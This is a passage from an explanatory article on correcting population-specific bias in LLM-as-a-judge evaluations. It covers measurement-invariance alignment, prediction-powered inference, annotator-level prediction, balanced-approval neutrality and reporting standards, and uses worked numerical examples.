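The penalty for each difference is roughly its square root, so a few large differences tend to add up to a smaller penalty than many medium ones. Suppose A's and B's models are equally good in the running example. If the method sets their means equal, two intercepts differ by 0.6, for a penalty of 2√0.6 = 1.55. If it sets B's mean 0.25 units lower, four intercepts differ by 0.2 and two by 0.4, for a penalty of 4√0.2 + 2√0.4 = 3.05. The method minimizes the penalty, so it chooses equal means, which is correct here. Like the DIF tests that need no anchors, it relies on most items being nearly fair.

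In the survey, the alignment method and the rejected scalar model gave similar country averages, which correlated at 0.996 for students' belief in their own ability and 0.966 for their belief in the value of science. But some comparisons differed. For example, the scalar model showed a substantial difference between Iceland and Greece on the value of science, while the alignment method showed essentially none.

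Nobody knows the true averages of real countries, so Marsh and colleagues also simulated 15 groups with known averages. These are the results with 1,000 people per group when a fifth of the parameters differed substantially:

| Method | Average error in group means | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Scalar model, ignoring the failed test | −0.129 | 0.029 |
| Freeing parameters one at a time | +0.225 | 0.075 |

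The stepwise search did worse than ignoring the problem, and the methods ranked the same way in the other conditions where invariance failed. This result doesn't count against freeing items 5 and 6 when human ratings have already identified them. Marsh and colleagues themselves prefer to use theory to specify a model in advance.

There are reasons to be cautious about alignment. Asparouhov and Muthén, who invented it, co-wrote the study, and the simulated data contained a few large differences and many small ones, which is the pattern alignment is designed to find. If most rubric items favoured A, alignment could estimate the wrong averages, and the model fit wouldn't reveal the error because it is always the same as the configural model's. Alignment also can't fix a rubric that fails the configural test or detect a bias that is the same on every item.

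### Correcting scores with human ratings

Human ratings can correct a bias even if it affects every item equally. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest estimator, which comes from a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human score)

People rate a random sample of the outputs, which supplies the second term. The judge's average comes from the outputs they didn't rate. Suppose people from both populations rate 100 of the 400 outputs in each set, with these results:

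| | A's models | B's models | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average on the other 300 outputs | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge minus A's raters | 0.0 | −0.1 | |
| **Corrected to A's standard** | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Judge minus B's raters | +0.1 | −0.3 | |
| **Corrected to B's standard** | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

The judge puts A's models 0.2 points ahead. They are 0.1 points ahead by A's standard and 0.2 points behind by B's. The correction removes the judge's bias relative to each population, but the populations still disagree about which models are better.

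The developer could simply average the human ratings and ignore the judge, but a good judge makes the estimate more precise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, chosen to minimise the error:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on unrated outputs − judge's average on rated outputs)

With λ = 1, this is the simple estimator. If the outputs were independent and the judge's scores correlated at 0.8 with human scores, 100 rated and 300 unrated outputs would be as informative as about 192 rated ones. With a correlation of 0.4, they would be equivalent to only about 114. Arawjo (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the squared correlation should be at least 0.4, and that a judge with a squared correlation below 0.2 is too poor to use.

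Arawjo also found that statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, probably because even a small bias can be statistically significant when a judge's scores have little noise. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels before it reports statistics, but detecting a bias of 0.2 points would take far more, as the calculations for the agreement tests showed.

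Each population's models need their own sample of human ratings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a correction that can remain valid on new data if the judge meets an assumption. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the judge's verdict must depend only on whether an answer is actually correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. For A and B, this assumption amounts to measurement invariance, which the judge has already failed to show.

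Suppose 60% of the outputs in each set really pass item 6. The judge recognises 90% of these passes in A's outputs but only 70% in B's, and it wrongly passes 20% of the failures in both. It will therefore pass 62% of A's outputs and 50% of B's. The correction is

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false-pass rate) / (recognition rate − false-pass rate)

Correcting both sets with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 43% for B, which widens the spurious gap between them from 12 to 17 percentage points.

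Fiedler found a more extreme case on a set of biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction shared between the models put it 33.0 points behind. PPI++ with a separate human sample for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 23.7), which is in the right direction but too large. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In such cases, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever estimator gives the most favourable result.

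### Predicting how individual people would rate

When human ratings are limited, a researcher could have an LLM predict how particular people from population B would rate the remaining outputs, using each person's past ratings. This avoids the stereotypes that can appear when a prompt only names a demographic group.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, choosing one response or "neutral". The researchers put up to eight of a person's judgements in the prompt and tested the model on 60 other pairs. In some conditions, the prompt also included a transcript of the person explaining those judgements.

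| Task | Judge without examples | With eight examples and explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48.2% | 58.1% | 9.9 points |
| Helpfulness | 50.0% | 55.8% | 5.8 points |

These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the recommended configuration. Across all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, the average gains were only 2.8 and 1.4 points. Examples from the person being predicted worked better than examples from somebody else, so some of the benefit was personal. But the method did not significantly beat always predicting that person's most frequent answer. On pairs where a person disagreed with the majority, it matched their answer about 36% of the time, hardly better than guessing among three options. The four models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

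*Beyond Demographics* also found people's own ratings more informative than their demographics. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from 2,614 annotators across five tasks, with a code that identified each annotator. Demographics helped mainly when an annotator's combination of traits was unique and so identified them as the code did. For annotators the model hadn't seen in training, neither the code nor the demographics helped noticeably. All the annotators were from the United States, so the results may not carry over to other countries.

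A developer therefore can't use this method to avoid recruiting people from B. The method's predictions could still serve as the judge's scores in the PPI++ estimator, which would correct any average error in them and give them little weight if they were poor.

### When the populations mean different things

If populations A and B disagree about what respect is, no improvement to the rubric or the judge can produce one correct ranking. The most direct solution is to publish two scores for every model, one by each population's standard. A developer choosing a model for users in B can then use B's score, and anyone can see where the two rankings differ.

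A developer who needs one model for both populations could score something else. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes "maximum equal approval" for controversial topics. The best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side accept as fairly including their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. Here is how it might apply to the question about taking a job abroad, with invented figures:

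| Reply | Approval in A | Approval in B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the decision to the user | 80% | 45% |
| Urges the user to talk to the parent first | 40% | 80% |
| Makes the case for each | 68% | 67% |
| Declines to advise | 30% | 30% |

The two populations approve of declining at exactly the same rate, but more people in both approve of the third reply. The definition therefore excludes any reply if another would raise approval in one population without lowering it in the other. Of the three remaining replies, the third has the most equal approval.

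Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea with 7,434 people in the United States and 20 political issues. Participants rated their approval of AI responses on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a 0-to-1 scale. Balanced responses, which gave each side a paragraph, averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. One-sided responses scored about 0.75 among people on the side they supported and below 0.5 among those on the other. The balanced response came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side.

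This option measures approval instead of respect, which changes the original question. It also assumes that both populations use the approval scale in the same way. If people in B agree more readily with any survey statement, equal scores would hide lower real approval in B.

Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest that if there is room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should be represented. With two positions, a group would need half the population to be sure of a place. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because it is subjective. Stray and colleagues claim only that some widely trusted neutral AIs should exist, not that every AI should be neutral. If a model serves only people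 in B, it isn't obvious why A's approval should matter.

### Could separate standards excuse harmful outputs?

Suppose a user whose relative hits them asks whether to leave home, and a model tuned to population B advises them to stay for the sake of the family. If most of B's raters call this advice respectful, a developer could publish a high score "by B's standard" and release the model. But the raters who approve may not be the people at risk, and an average score can hide the fact that some people in B would object.

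Defenders of separate standards can reply that such standards should apply only where people can reasonably differ. Every output should have to meet a common minimum for physical safety, and high scores on other items shouldn't make up for failing it. Publishing both populations' scores also exposes a disagreement that a pooled average would hide, and a score that describes B's opinion doesn't oblige anyone to release the model.

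This reply is convincing for dangers that evidence can establish and that experts from both populations recognise, but less so for disputed harms, such as the damage that pressure to obey a parent may do to an adult child. If A's experts write the minimum, they may include their own values. If they leave disputed harms out, the majority in B decides for everyone else there. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that real conflicts often involve large differences in power, which equal approval doesn't account for. A developer can reduce the problem by publishing the reasons for each item in the minimum and reporting separate ratings from the people most likely to be affected, such as young adults in B.

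### What a report should state

Reporting standards are low at present. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. A report on the running example might contain the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The judge | Exact model version, full prompt and scoring dates |
| Who validated it | Three people from A and three from B rated 100 outputs from each set, without knowing which population each model was tuned for |
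| Agreement | Separate figures for each population's raters on each set of outputs |
| Levels of invariance | Configural and metric invariance held; scalar invariance failed (CFI fell from 1.00 to 0.92) |
| Size of the bias | B's outputs scored 0.6 points too low on items 5 and 6, or 0.2 points on the six-item average, with confidence intervals |
| Items removed | Items 5 and 6; A's lead fell from 0.2 points to 0 |
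| Correction | None, or an estimator with a separate human sample for each set of models |
| Comparisons the evidence doesn't support | Which population's models show more respect for the user's own choice |

Reports should give results from both before and after removing items, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the removal. Fiedler recommends saying what kind of uncertainty each confidence interval covers, such as the choice of test questions or of human-rated outputs. In the example, the interval must also reflect the choice of tuned models, because each population has only 20 of them. For pass-or-fail items, Fiedler recommends reporting how often the judge recognises real passes and real failures, and how its overall accuracy differs between the models compared.

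The last row of the table needs the most care, because readers will compare any two numbers on the same scale. Metric invariance is enough to compare how much new training improved each set of models. Scalar invariance also allows comparisons of their average quality, but neither is enough to compare single outputs across populations. If only people from A validated the judge, every conclusion is about respect as A understands it. The results also apply only to the populations, judge version and prompt that the developer tested.
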